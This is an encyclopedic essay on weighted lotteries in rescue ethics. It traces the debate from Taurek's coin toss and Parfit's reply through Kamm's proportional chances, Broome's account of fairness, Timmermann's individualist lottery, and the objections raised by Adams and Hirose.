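# Weighted lotteries: giving larger groups or stronger claims a bigger chance

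## The rescue problem, Taurek's coin toss and what a claim is

A weighted lottery allocates a scarce good by chance, but gives a larger group, or a person with a stronger claim, a better chance of winning, though never a certain win. Philosophers have mostly discussed such lotteries in connection with rescues, where someone can help one group or another but not both. Much of that discussion goes back to John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), in which he denied that a rescuer has to save the larger group and said that he would toss a coin. Most ethicists disagree with him. Weighted lotteries appeal to those who reject the coin toss but still want the smaller group to have some chance.

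Taurek borrowed his main case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone owns the entire supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. The owner has made no promises to any of them, all six are strangers to him, and none of them is about to discover a cure or end a war. The question is whom he should save.

Most people would give the drug to the five without much thought. This follows the greatest-number rule, which is to save as many people as possible, with no lottery. Taurek's coin toss follows the equal-chance rule, which gives every group the same chance of being saved, whatever its size. A weighted lottery falls between the two. In its simplest form, the proportional lottery, a group's chance is proportional to its size, so a group of five out of six people has a five-in-six chance.

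| Rule | Chance for the five | Chance for David | Survivors on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest number | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Proportional lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4⅓ |
| Equal chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

The last column gives the average number of survivors over many repetitions of the same choice. For the proportional lottery it is 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1. Compared with simply saving the five, the coin loses two more lives on average, and the proportional lottery loses two thirds of a life more. With fifty people against David, the coin loses 24.5 more lives on average than saving the fifty, while the proportional lottery loses about 0.96 more. When only one person is on the other side, the proportional lottery's average extra loss is always less than one life, however large the group, because that person's chance of being saved shrinks as the group grows.

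### Taurek's argument

Taurek starts from an exception that many people who believe in saving the greater number would make. If David is the owner's friend, they would say, the owner does nothing wrong by giving him the drug. Taurek finds it hard to hold both views. If five deaths are so much worse than one that any impartial person must prevent them, then the owner's liking for David is a weak reason to let the five die. Taurek compares the owner to an army doctor who has a little of the army's drug left and must choose between five sick soldiers and a friend who is a citizen of another country. Nobody thinks the friendship releases the doctor from treating the soldiers. So either the owner would be wrong to save his friend, or he never had a duty to save the five.

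For anyone who thinks it is wrong to save the friend, Taurek changes the case again and makes David the owner of the drug. Taurek thinks David plainly does not have to give it up and die. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he can reply, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if the five die, and worse for David if David dies. David wrongs nobody by keeping the drug. None of the strangers has a claim on it, and Taurek does not see how five people who each lack a claim could acquire one as a group.

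To extend his argument from David to everyone else, Taurek claims that whatever a person may choose for himself, a third party may choose on his behalf, provided the third party has no special obligations to the others. So if David may save himself, a stranger may save him too. Taurek accepts an awkward consequence. He thinks a person may keep his own arm even when giving it up would save a stranger's life, so he also thinks a bystander may save the one person's arm and let the other person die.

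Taurek's position rests on a view about what makes a death matter. If a fire threatened six objects that he valued equally, he would save the five in one room rather than the sixth in another, because five of them are worth five times as much to him. He refuses to think of people this way. A person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and none of the five loses any more because four others die as well. He says the same of pain, since nobody in a crowd of people with minor headaches has a migraine. He therefore thinks we should compare David's loss with each other person's loss, one at a time. Each comparison comes out equal, and would even with fifty people on the other side, so Taurek says he would toss a coin in that case too.

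### How much the coin is supposed to prove

Taurek's negative thesis is that the size of a group is not in itself a reason to save it. His positive thesis is that a coin toss best expresses equal concern for everyone. One can hold the negative thesis without the positive one. The philosopher Zach Barnett notes in *Save the Five* (2021) that some sceptics about numbers want a random draw for the sake of fairness, while others think only that the rescuer is free to save either group.

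Taurek writes, "Perhaps I could flip a coin," and elsewhere describes what he would do, or is inclined to do, though many readers have taken him to mean that the rescuer must toss the coin. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, emphasize this wording because it leaves room for other ways of showing concern for each person. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, lists the readers on both sides (Iwao Hirose appears on both, for works from different years) and settles on a weak reading, on which the rescuer may save the many, save the few, or toss a coin. On this reading, tossing a coin expresses equal concern best but is neither required nor morally better than picking a group. The weak reading fits the text, and it makes Taurek less opposed to weighted lotteries than he seems. He would deny that the size of a group gives anyone a reason to weight the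 draw, but on this reading nothing he says forbids a rescuer to weight it.

Taurek also does not think that every choice is permissible. As Muñoz points out, a rescuer who can save either Bob alone or both Bob and Cait must save both, because leaving Cait behind would help no one.

Lang and Lawlor think that the two theses are in tension. In their example, Catherine is on one rock and Jules and Jim are on another. For Jules, a one-half chance is better than none and worse than a certainty, but nothing in his own situation makes one half the right chance. It is right because Catherine has the same chance, which one can see only by looking at several people at once. They ask why, if Taurek may do this to compare people's chances, a rescuer may not do it to see how many get off the rocks alive. They compare the case to that of someone who has made six equally important promises to six people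 and can keep either five of them or the remaining one. It would be odd to say that she has no reason to keep the five unless a single person receives all five benefits.

The analogy counts against Taurek's habit of asking who exactly is better off, because five people are, each of them separately. It seems to fall short of proving that numbers count, since Taurek could accept comparing people and still refuse to add them up. But it does show that the fact that no one person suffers the combined loss is not, on its own, much of an argument for tossing a coin.

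### Parfit's reply

The best-known answer came a year later in Derek Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). Its most damaging objection is to Taurek's inference that because David may save himself, a third party may save him too. Most people think that they may give some priority to their own lives and limbs. Parfit calls such a permission agent-relative, meaning that David may save himself because the life is his own. A stranger who saves David is not saving his own life, so David's permission does not pass to him. If the permission were not agent-relative, it would lead to the very strange result that nobody has to relieve one stranger's agony in preference to another stranger's minor pain, even when the helper would lose nothing by relieving either. Parfit could think of no one besides Taurek who held the assumptions that lead there, and Taurek gives no argument for them.

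The case of the friend is similar. If David is only an acquaintance, one can agree with Taurek that liking him is too weak a reason to override a duty to save the five, and conclude that the owner should save them after all. If the owner loves David, losing him would be terrible, and a duty to save strangers might lapse for the owner but still bind someone with nothing to lose.

Taurek does not deny that fifty headaches over one person's life involve more suffering than one headache. Parfit thinks "more suffering" means the same thing when the fifty headaches belong to fifty people, even though no one feels all of the pain. Taurek may instead mean that pains in different people cannot together make an outcome worse, however much pain there is. That is a moral claim, and it needs its own defence. Taurek presents it as a natural extension of the common belief that one should spare a person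 a great harm before sparing any number of others a small one. Parfit replies that people can instead hold that belief because the person facing the great harm may be the one who would end up worst off. That reason does not apply when all the harms are equal, as they are in the drug case.

Taurek ended by saying that a policy of saving the larger number fails to show equal concern for each person, much as a policy of saving the clever first would. Parfit drew the opposite conclusion from equal concern in his last lines: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

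Parfit's inference from "each counts for one" to "more count for more" has a gap, which Muñoz finds by comparing rescues with votes. Suppose Al is on one side, Bob and Cait are on the other, and each prefers his or her own survival. Under majority rule, Bob and Cait outvote Al, which corresponds to a duty to save the two. Under a unanimity rule, each person has a veto, so Bob and Cait cannot outvote Al. This corresponds to Taurek's view that neither group's interests defeat the other's, so the rescuer may save either. Swapping any two names, with everything else unchanged, alters neither rule's verdict. Social choice theorists call this property anonymity, and it is a natural way of spelling out "each counts for one". Of the two rules, only majority rule is also responsive, meaning that one more vote breaks a tie. Parfit's inference needs responsiveness, which equality by itself does not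 provide. Frances Kamm tries to provide it with her balancing argument, on which an extra person ought to be able to break a tie.

So insisting that people are equals is not enough to refute Taurek. That does not make his view attractive, and Muñoz himself calls it extreme, "bordering on incredible". Appealing to equality alone does not refute the proportional lottery either, since it is also anonymous. If David changes places with one of the five, whoever is now alone has a 1/6 chance, as David had.

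Parfit concedes in a footnote that there is something to be said for tossing a coin, because it gives everyone an equal chance, and he asks whether that is enough. This concession has mattered throughout the later debate. If the choice is between saving one stranger and saving another, tossing a coin achieves something and loses nothing. If it is between one stranger's life and another's arm, a coin would give the second person a chance, but the first might die as a result, and Parfit thinks this outweighs the case for the coin. He thinks the same about David and the five. It is bad luck for David, and in a way unfair, but a coin would only move the bad luck to someone else.

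Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, argued that numbers and equal chances both matter, and that neither always decides. Ten years later, Lang and Lawlor tested this mixed view on two cases. In the first, a country with a single meteorite-destroying gun can protect either an island of 100,000,002 people or another of 100,000,001. They think it seems absurd to let one extra inhabitant decide, and they would toss a coin. In the second, the choice is between the larger island and Tom, a man alone in the Pacific, and they would save the island. They explain that in the first case one additional life is weighed against the one-half chance that a hundred million people would have had from a coin toss.

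They admit that their view does not tell a rescuer what to do in the many cases in between, and they do not regard this as a defect. A proportional lottery gives an answer in every case, and it comes surprisingly close to both of their verdicts. Each of the two islands would have a chance of one half, to eight decimal places, and Tom's chance would be one in 100,000,003. The lottery differs from their view, and from Parfit's, in the small cases. David would have a one-in-six chance of living, which means a one-in-six risk that five people die.

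### Claims

Much of this argument is about claims. A claim is a reason, owed to a particular person, for that person to receive a good. David's need for the drug gives him a claim to it. If David were also about to invent a vaccine, that would be another reason to save him, but not a claim of his, because the need for the vaccine is other people's. Claims can differ in strength. Someone who will die without a drug has a stronger claim to it than someone who will lose a finger. In the drug case all six claims are equally strong.

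Taurek uses the word "claim" more strictly. He thinks that none of the six has a claim on someone else's drug, which is partly why he feels free to say only what he would do. He treats jointly owned resources differently. He imagines a volcanic island with many inhabitants waiting at the north end, a handful at the south end, and one Coast Guard ship halfway between. Most people would be outraged if the captain tossed a coin and sailed south. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he bases that duty on an agreement among the islanders, who all have an equal claim on the ship. If they had chosen a policy before anyone knew where he would be when the volcano erupted, they could all have accepted "go where there are most people", because it would give each of them the best chance of rescue.

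The agreement fails if most of the islanders live permanently in the north. The southerners know they will be in the minority, so an equal contribution to the ship buys them much less. Taurek thinks they could reasonably hold out for a policy that gives them a real chance, or for a lower price. Parfit prefers the lower price. If David pays for a rescue service that will always pass him over, the five should pay his share. Parfit argues that if the unfairness of charging David justified a coin toss, it would justify one even when he stood to lose only his umbrella, because the charge would still be unfair. No one would accept a coin toss between five lives and an umbrella.

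### Kinds of fairness

Whether a rule treats claims fairly can mean several things, and people who disagree about lotteries are often talking about different ones.

Comparative fairness concerns how people's claims fare relative to one another. If the owner pours the drug down the sink, comparative fairness is perfect, because all six claims fare alike. John Broome built a theory of fairness on comparisons of this sort, in which claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, though Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, thinks that readers have generally misunderstood the theory's structure. Absolute fairness concerns how many claims the owner satisfies, and how fully, without comparing people. Pouring the drug away satisfies none, saving David satisfies one, and saving the five satisfies five. A coin toss does well on comparative fairness but poorly on absolute fairness. Lang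 and Lawlor appeal to absolute fairness when they defend the greatest-number rule on the ground that it satisfies as many claims to rescue as possible.

One can also judge a procedure's fairness ex ante, by the chances people have before the draw, or ex post, by what they end up with afterwards. Before the coin lands, David and each of the five have a one-half chance of living. If it lands tails, David has the whole supply and the five have nothing. A lottery can be equal ex ante, but it will be unequal ex post because somebody dies.

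How unequal the result is depends on the measure. Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman have argued that saving five people out of six comes closer to an equal distribution than saving one. Muñoz observes that the two results are equally unequal on another familiar measure, which adds up the differences between every pair of people. There are five unequal pairs whether David is the only one who lives or the only one who dies.

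The phrase "before the draw" is complicated by the fact that random processes other than a lottery can also distribute chances. Barnett imagines that the six people are still together. A random process will soon put five of them on a big island and one on a small island, and the rescuers must decide now where to send their only ship. If they send it to the big island, each person has a 5/6 chance of rescue. If they toss a coin between the islands, each has a 1/2 chance. A proportional lottery between the islands would give each person a chance of 5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.72. All three policies give everyone an equal chance ex ante, but sending the ship to the big island gives each person the highest chance. Barnett argues that even someone who shares Taurek's concern for equal chances should agree to it.

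Barnett asks what changes once the six are on their islands. Suppose that a die assigns their places at midnight and nobody learns the result until morning. If people's actual positions are what matters, the rescuers should send the ship to the big island at 11:59 and perhaps toss a coin at 12:01, although they have learned nothing in between. If knowledge is what matters, it is hard to say how much the rescuers need, and whether a name, a social security number or a photograph of the person on the small island would be enough. Barnett doubts that there is a principled answer. He directs the question at Taurek's followers, but it is just as awkward for anyone who would have sent the ship straight to the big island the night before and would hold a weighted draw in the morning.

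## Kamm's procedure of proportional chances

The procedure of proportional chances, which philosophers associate with Frances Kamm, derives the proportional lottery's odds from individuals' baseline chances. Without this derivation, the odds might look like an arbitrary point between the coin toss and the greatest-number rule. If n people need rescue, each starts with a baseline chance of 1/n, the chance each would have if the rescuer could save only one person and drew a name from a hat. People whom the rescuer can save together then pool their baseline chances, and the rescuer draws between the groups, so a group of k people has a chance of k/n.

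In the drug case, each of the six has a baseline chance of 1/6. The five pool their chances and get 5/6, while David has nobody to pool with and keeps his 1/6. The owner could decide with one roll of a die, giving David the drug on a six. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, works through smaller cases in which people arrive one at a time.

| Groups | Baseline chance | Larger group | Smaller group |
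|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 v 1 | 1/3 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 v 1 | 1/4 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 v 2 | 1/5 | 60% | 40% |

The formula also works for more than two groups, as long as nobody belongs to more than one. Vong (2016), in *Against Always Benefiting the Greater Number*, imagines a hundred people scattered over twenty islands, with a typhoon coming and time to evacuate only one island. The largest has eight inhabitants, five others have seven each, and the smallest has one. The greatest-number rule saves the eight and gives the other 92 people no chance. Under proportional chances, the island of eight has an 8 per cent chance and the person living alone has a 1 per cent chance. The procedure would save 5.62 people on average, compared with 8 under the greatest-number rule and 5 under an equal draw among the islands. With many groups, proportional chances can therefore lead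 to well over one more death on average than the greatest-number rule.

### Every extra person changes the chances

The procedure's main attraction is that an extra person raises their group's chance of rescue. Suppose a rescuer is about to toss a coin between A and B when she notices C on the same rock as B. If she still tosses the coin, she decides exactly as she would have without C. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, attributes this complaint against the equal-chance rule to both Kamm and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Under proportional chances, C's presence raises the chance that the rescuer goes to that rock from 1/2 to 2/3.

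The greatest-number rule does respond to C's arrival, since it replaces the coin toss with a certain rescue for her and B. But many other arrivals don't change whom the rescuer must save. If a third person joins B and C, she makes no difference to the decision, but she has little to complain about because the rescuer saves her anyway. Someone who then joins A has more to complain about, because the rescuer still saves the other three and the newcomer dies without having affected the decision. Under proportional chances, he raises his group's chance from 25 to 40 per cent.

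Saunders proves that adding a person to a group always raises its chance of rescue, provided there is someone on the other side. Suppose a group has k of the n people, with k less than n, and one more person joins it. Its chance goes from k/n to (k + 1)/(n + 1). Multiplying both by n(n + 1) gives k(n + 1), which is kn + k, and n(k + 1), which is kn + n. The second is larger because n is larger than k. The proof works whether the group is the larger or the smaller one. If k equals n, the group is already certain of rescue because there is nobody on the other side.

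When one person joins a group of k people, out of n people in total, the group's chance rises by (n − k)/(n(n + 1)). This increase shrinks as the group grows. The second person on B's rock adds 1/6 to its chance, the third adds 1/12 and the fourth adds 1/20. If a thousand people are on each side, one more adds about 0.025 percentage points. Saunders compares this to sharing a pie among more people, where each slice gets smaller but the slices stay equal.

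A defender of the greatest-number rule could reply that a person can be counted without changing the result. The rescuer counts everybody, and any of them could have been decisive if the numbers had been different. Saunders points out that a defender of the coin toss can say the same. C makes no difference when she is next to B, but if B had not been there, C's presence would have obliged the rescuer to toss a coin instead of saving A. This seems right, so nobody can use C's complaint against the coin toss and then appeal to hypothetical differences to defend saving the many. The complaint helps the weighted lottery only if rescuers owe each person an actual effect on the decision, and Saunders does not claim to have proved that they do.

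Adding several people at once can still leave the chances unchanged. If groups of 2 and 1 grow to 4 and 2, the larger group has a 2/3 chance before and after. Yet each of the three newcomers changes that chance when they are added one at a time. The first two join the larger group and raise its chance from 67 per cent to 75 and then 80, and the third joins the smaller group and brings it back to 67.

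Adams considers a case of this kind, in which a rescuer tosses a coin between two people and then discovers that each has a companion. Adams thinks that a believer in proportional chances should let the result stand, because each pair had the one-half chance it should have had, even though the rescuer did not know about the companions. But the companions could make the same complaint that C made against the coin toss. It seems, then, that a procedure can give groups the right chances without fully taking account of each person in them.

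### What Kamm endorsed

The idea of giving unequal groups unequal chances is older than Kamm's work on it. Saunders lists three sources for weighted lotteries. The earliest is Gregory Kavka's *The numbers should count* (1979), published two years after Taurek's article. The others are Kamm's "Equal Treatment and Equal Chances" (1985) and a 2004 paper by Jens Timmermann.

Kamm's position is easy to get wrong, because philosophers cite her on both sides. Saunders cites the 1985 article as a source for weighted lotteries, while Adams cites it for the view that a rescuer can be required to save the greater number without adding up different people's interests. Cureton (2009) says in *Degrees of Fairness and Proportional Chances* that her book *Morality, Mortality* (1993) offers several arguments for proportional chances, but Vong lists the book among defences of always benefiting the greater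 number.

Cureton's wording suggests how both can be right. He says that Kamm offers arguments for proportional chances, but that Timmermann and Dan Brock, who wrote about choosing recipients for organ transplants, "explicitly endorse" them. One can argue that a procedure is fair without holding that rescuers must use it. When Kamm discusses what to do, she favours saving the many. In a 2003 interview, which Voorhoeve published as *Frances Kamm* (2009), she considered a choice between protecting one person or five others from the same violation of their rights. She said that we should save the five, and that her view of people's moral status had "nothing to do with a refusal to count numbers". Tyler Doggett, in *What is Wrong with Kamm's and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, also takes her to be trying to explain why a rescuer must save the many, though he thinks her explanation fails.

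A review of Hirose's book *Moral Aggregation* outlines one of Kamm's arguments. A needs a whole dose of a drug, and B and C need half each. It is worse if B and C both die than if only B dies. B's death is just as bad as A's, so substituting A's death for B's shows that it is worse if B and C die than if A dies. The argument never adds one person's well-being to another's.

As it stands, the argument applies too widely. Suppose that saving B would also cure C's sore throat. By the same reasoning, the rescuer should save B, but Kamm thinks that a sore throat should not deprive A of an even chance of living. She calls the cure an irrelevant good, meaning one too slight to affect a choice between lives. She has also suggested that one extra life might be irrelevant in this sense when choosing between 1,000 people and 1,001, in which case a coin toss would be right. Proportional chances would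 be almost the same as a coin toss there, giving the larger group 50.02 per cent.

Balancing and proportional chances work differently in a case like 3 v 2. Balancing removes opposing claims in equal numbers and decides by what remains, whereas a proportional lottery keeps every claim in the draw. Kamm revisited balancing and tie-breaking in *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005). Adams finds in that paper the principle that if a rescuer ought to save one group, she still ought to save it after one more person joins each side, because the newcomers balance each other. In a proportional lottery, the newcomers reduce the larger group's chance, which falls from 2/3 to 3/5 when 2 v 1 becomes 3 v 2 and approaches one half as more pairs arrive. Someone could think both procedures fair but could not follow both in such a case. The evidence suggests that Kamm developed the case for proportional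 chances but would still save the five in an ordinary rescue.

### Broome's objection

Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, rejects Kamm's arguments for three procedures that she describes in *Morality, Mortality* and considers fair. He holds that the only fair way to choose between five people and one is to toss a coin.

His reason comes from his theory of proportional satisfaction. As Saunders explains it, perfect fairness between people with equal claims would mean saving all of them or none. When the rescuer can save only some, an equal chance is a substitute for equal satisfaction. David's claim is as strong as anyone else's, so he should have the same chance as each of the five. The five live or die together, so each has the same chance as the group. David's chance and the group's must therefore be equal and add up to one, which makes each one half.

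Saunders sides with Kamm. He thinks fairness requires equal consideration of people's claims, which need not lead to equal satisfaction or even equal chances of satisfaction. On this view, David has no complaint about his 1/6 chance, because his claim counted for as much as anyone else's. The five have a better chance only because there are more of them on the same side. Saunders also follows Brad Hooker in doubting that saving nobody could be the fairest option. In his view, giving each of two people a 10 per cent chance would be unfair to both if the rescuer could have given each of them 50 per cent.

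In practice Broome would not toss the coin. He thinks the good of saving five people outweighs the unfairness to David, so the rescuer should save them directly. He and Kamm would apparently do the same thing in the drug case, but they disagree about whether a weighted draw would be fair to David.

For Kamm and Saunders, a weighted lottery can itself be fair, but someone who accepts Broome's account of fairness could defend it only as a compromise between a fair coin toss and the better result of saving the five. Cureton argues that, on at least one way of measuring the value of different degrees of fairness, this compromise should give each group a chance proportional to its size.

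A simple measure, not necessarily Cureton's own, does this. Let p be the chance of the larger group, which has k of the n people. Raising p from 0 to 1 increases the average number of survivors by 2k − n. Unfairness is the sum of the squared differences between each person's chance and one half, with a total of 1 counted as being as bad as one death. Everyone's chance is either p or 1 − p, so the unfairness is n(p − 1/2)². Average survivors minus unfairness is highest when 2k − n = 2n(p − 1/2), which gives p = k/n.

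The result depends on how much fairness counts. If it counts twice as much, the best chance for the pair in 2 v 1 is 7/12 instead of 2/3. If it counts half as much, the best chance is 5/6. Proportional chances are a possible compromise, but showing that they are the right one would take a further argument.

### Exactly proportional, or only larger

A weighted lottery need not be proportional. A rescuer could, for example, always give the larger of two groups a 60 per cent chance. But then adding a third person to a group of two, with one person on the other side, would not change either group's chance, and the lottery would lose its main advantage over a coin toss.

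Weightings other than k/n also meet the requirement that each person make a difference. If a rescuer weights each group by the square of its size, for example, the larger group's chance is 4/5 in 2 v 1, 9/10 in 3 v 1 and 9/13 in 3 v 2. Every newcomer still improves the chances of the group he or she joins.

Proportional chances follow from a stronger requirement, that people with equal claims should have an equal positive impact on the choice of group. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, take this principle from Vong. If each of n people contributes the same amount to the chance of his or her own group, and nothing to any other, each must contribute 1/n for the chances to add up to one. A group of k then gets k/n. The squared lottery violates the principle. In 2 v 1, each member of the pair contributes 2/5 and the person alone only 1/5,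 although all three claims are equally strong. Tank and colleagues note that Kamm's, Timmermann's and Vong's procedures all give the same chances when no one belongs to more than one group.

Equal impact can mean saving far fewer people on average. Tank and colleagues imagine 1,500 people, with 500 in one group and the other 1,000 in 500 separate pairs. The rescuer can save the large group or any one pair. Proportional chances give the large group a 1/3 chance, so two times out of three the rescuer saves only two people, and the average number of survivors is 168. The squared lottery would give the large group a chance of about 99 per cent and save 496 people on average.

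Tank and colleagues would still keep equal impact, because concern for comparative fairness is what leads people to want a lottery in the first place. This is a good reply to those who, like Kamm and Saunders, think fairness can require a weighted lottery. It has less force for someone who accepts a lottery on Broome's account and is trading fairness against lives. With 500 people in one group, that person has strong reason to prefer steeper odds than proportional ones. Saunders says that his defence of weighted lotteries is not necessarily a defence of proportional ones, though he finds it hard to think of a rationale for anything else. The derivation of k/n also assumes that people may pool their chances. Hirose disputes this, arguing that once B and C have pooled theirs, they no longer have the same chance as A.

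## Timmermann's individualist lottery

Jens Timmermann arrives at the same odds as Kamm without pooling anyone's chances. In *The Individualist Lottery* (2004), he puts A alone on one island and B and C together on another, with a rescuer who has time to reach only one island. She spins a wheel of fortune with three equal sectors, one for each person. If the wheel stops at A's name, she saves A. If it stops at B's, she sets out to save B, and Timmermann holds that once she reaches the island she must save C too, because she can. By the same reasoning, if C wins, she must also save B.

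In the long run the rescuer goes to B and C two times out of three. In the drug case, a wheel with six sectors gives the five a 5/6 chance of living and David a 1/6 chance. The random ballot, in which one randomly drawn ballot decides for everybody, uses the same device for voting.

### Counting people without counting numbers

Everyone has the same chance of winning the draw, but people also survive if someone else in their group wins. B has a 1/3 chance of winning and another 1/3 chance of being saved because C wins. In the drug case, each of the five has a 1/6 chance of winning and a 4/6 chance of being saved because one of the other four wins. David survives only if he wins. Timmermann's rescuer could add up the five's chances before the draw, as Kamm's does, but she doesn't need the total.

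In a passage Barnett quotes, Timmermann writes, "We neither count, nor aggregate, nor quantify." The rescuer need not know how many people are on each island. (Making a wheel with equal sectors takes some counting, but putting names in a hat does not.) Suppose she has a list of five passengers and knows they have reached two islands, but not who is on which. She can draw a name and then find out where that person is. For a proportional lottery, she would need the number of passengers on each island, or at least the ratio, but not their names. If three are on one island and two on the other, both lotteries give the islands chances of 3/5 and 2/5.

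Timmermann adds that the lottery never balances off or discounts anyone's claim. Kamm's balancing argument would leave a single claim to determine the outcome, but on the wheel all five people keep their sectors.

He calls his procedure "practically, but not philosophically, equivalent" to a proportional lottery, in words that Adams quotes. The practical part holds as long as nobody belongs to more than one group. As for the rest, Tank and colleagues note that groups play no role in Timmermann's procedure itself. (Where people do belong to several groups, the rescuer may have to repeat the draw among those she can still save along with the winner.)

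It is less clear whether there is much of a philosophical difference. In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen classifies Timmermann as holding that numbers partly count, which he defines as the view that a rescuer ought to use a procedure that gives the larger group a better chance. The individualist lottery does this, so the label fits its effects. But Timmermann's claim is about the rescuer's reasons, and she never treats the size of a group as a reason to go to it. She spins the wheel because six people need her, and she saves the winner's companions because each of them needs her and she can now help them without making anyone else worse off.

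Taurek could accept much of this reasoning. He also wants to show equal concern for each person, and he would also have to save Cait along with Bob when leaving her behind would help no one. But Taurek's coin gives everyone an equal chance of surviving, whereas Timmermann's wheel equalizes only the chance of winning. David may reply that an equal chance of winning is worth less to him than to people who can survive even if they lose. Timmermann answers that David can bemoan his bad luck in being alone but cannot complain of unfair treatment, because the rescuer gave him the same chance of winning as everyone else.

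That answer assumes that giving people equal chances is enough to treat them fairly, but sometimes it isn't. In an example of Iwao Hirose's that Saunders discusses, two hungry people could share two loaves of bread. Tossing one coin for both loaves would give them equal chances but would be less fair than giving each person a loaf. Saunders replies that the example shows only that outcomes matter too. A raffle that removes the first winner's name before the second draw gives each person one loaf. When the good is indivisible, as with a place on the only boat, he sees nothing wrong with distributing chances of getting it.

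The rescuer may also not owe anyone a draw. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, asks you to imagine you are one of two people in danger. The rescuer may either toss a fair coin or save the person whose name she wrote down earlier. If you have no idea whose name she wrote, you have no reason to hope for the coin, so the coin does not seem to be a benefit in itself. Henning concludes that anyone who agrees with Taurek that there is no duty to save the many must also allow a rescuer to save the few without a lottery. If that is right, David has no complaint against the wheel, but he would also have had none if the rescuer had simply picked the five. Timmermann would then have found a permissible procedure without showing that anyone is obliged to use it.

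### People the rescuer notices late

Adams finds an exception to the practical equivalence when a rescuer notices more people after holding a draw. In his main case, John sees one person on a first rock and two on a second, and can save only one group. He holds a proportional lottery, with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, and the person on the first rock wins. As John swims there, he notices a third person on the second rock. He draws again, with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and the second rock wins, so he turns round. Then he notices two more people, one on each rock, which makes two on the first and four on the second. He still has time to reach either rock or to hold another draw.

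For two people against four, the correct chances are 1/3 and 2/3. John gave the rocks these chances in his first draw, when he was wrong about the number of people but right about the proportions. Adams thinks a believer in proportional lotteries should say that a draw with the right proportions stands. If so, John must turn round again and save the two people on the first rock. A moment earlier he had a duty to save the people on the second rock, and the only change is that he has seen one more person on each.

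Adams argues that equal respect rules this out. If a rescuer has most reason to save one group, and one more person then joins each group, she cannot now be required to go straight to the other group. The newcomer to that group could reverse her duty only by having a stronger claim than the newcomer to the first, and their claims are equal. Adams calls this the Anti-Transformation Requirement. It is weaker than Kamm's balancing principle, which would require John to keep swimming to the second rock, because it would also let him hold a new draw.

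The individualist lottery passes this test. Whenever John notices someone, that person had no sector on the wheel and so no chance of winning. John must therefore draw again, and he ends up spinning a wheel with six names. On Adams's reading, then, only the proportional lottery reverses his duty.

This reading makes two assumptions that a believer in proportional lotteries can question. One is that a draw with the right proportions counts even if it left some people out. Adams defends this by saying he cannot see why a proportional lottery would ever be enough if the exact number of people mattered, and not only the share in each group. But the derivation from baseline chances suggests an answer, because on it a group gets its chance from its members, and the people John had not seen contributed nothing to his first draw. Someone who accepts proportional chances for this reason can tell John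 to draw again. Adams's reading suits someone who wants proportional odds only as a compromise between fairness and saving lives, since that compromise depends only on the proportions.

The other assumption is that a draw John has abandoned can come back into force. If he had gone directly from seeing three people to seeing six, there would have been no reversal, because he would have been swimming to the first rock all along. The reversal happens only because a second draw replaced the first and the first then came back. Henning says that a lottery gives someone a 50 per cent chance only if people afterwards treat its result as binding. By this standard, John's first draw gave nobody a 1/3 chance, since he dropped the result as soon as he saw the third person.

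A believer in proportional lotteries could therefore hold that a draw stands until the rescuer learns that its odds were wrong, and then lapses for good. When John has seen all six people, his first draw has lapsed and his second had the wrong odds, so he must draw again. Under this rule, two newcomers can never send a rescuer to the other group without a new draw, because either her latest draw still stands or she needs another. The rule also doesn't change the odds. Provided John would notice the same people in the same order wherever he swam, the pair on the first rock has a 1/3 chance whether he goes back to the first draw or makes a third.

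Drawing again can also have an odd result. Suppose the wheel stops at B, and the rescuer then notices a fourth person, D, next to B, who had no sector on the wheel. If the rescuer spins a new wheel with four names to take account of D, her chance of living falls from certainty to 3/4. The rescuer could spin again only when the newcomer is on the losing side, but this would be unfair to A, who would have to win both spins. A's chance would be 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, instead of the fair 1/4.

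A smaller draw avoids both problems. The rescuer keeps the first result but gives D a 1/4 chance of replacing the winner. Each of the four people then has a 1/4 chance of winning overall. A, for example, has a 1/3 chance of winning the first spin and a 3/4 chance of not being replaced, and 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. If B wins the first spin, the rescuer can skip the extra draw, because she will go to B and D's island either way.

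### Hirose's two objections

In a 2007 article, which Saunders answers, Hirose raised two objections to proportional chances, neither of which depends on late discoveries. The first builds on his complaint that pooling leaves A with a worse chance than B and C. If the aim is for each person to have a 1/3 chance, B and C should not be able to combine theirs. The rescuer could keep all three at 1/3 by saving only the person she draws. She could also save A one time in three, B and C together one time in three, and nobody the rest of the time. Hirose calls this wasteful and thinks the rescuer should give people the highest equal chance she can, which is 1/2, by tossing Taurek's coin.

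Timmermann can reply that he never pools anything and that B and C merely benefit if the other wins. But this does not fully answer the objection, since A can still ask why the rescuer should give everyone an equal chance of winning the lottery when she could have given everyone an equal chance of surviving.

Hirose's second objection is that Timmermann's reasoning gives no grounds for drawing winners instead of losers. The rescuer knows that she cannot save everyone, so she could use the wheel to pick someone not to save. If it stops at B or C, she goes to A, because on B and C's island she would have to save them both. A now has a 2/3 chance of living, and B and C have a 1/3 chance. In the drug case this inverse lottery, which nobody would recommend, would give David a 5/6 chance and the five only 1/6.

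| Procedure for A against B and C | A's chance | Chance for each of B and C | Survivors on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save only the person drawn | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1½ |
| Individualist lottery | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1⅔ |
| Inverse lottery | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1⅓ |

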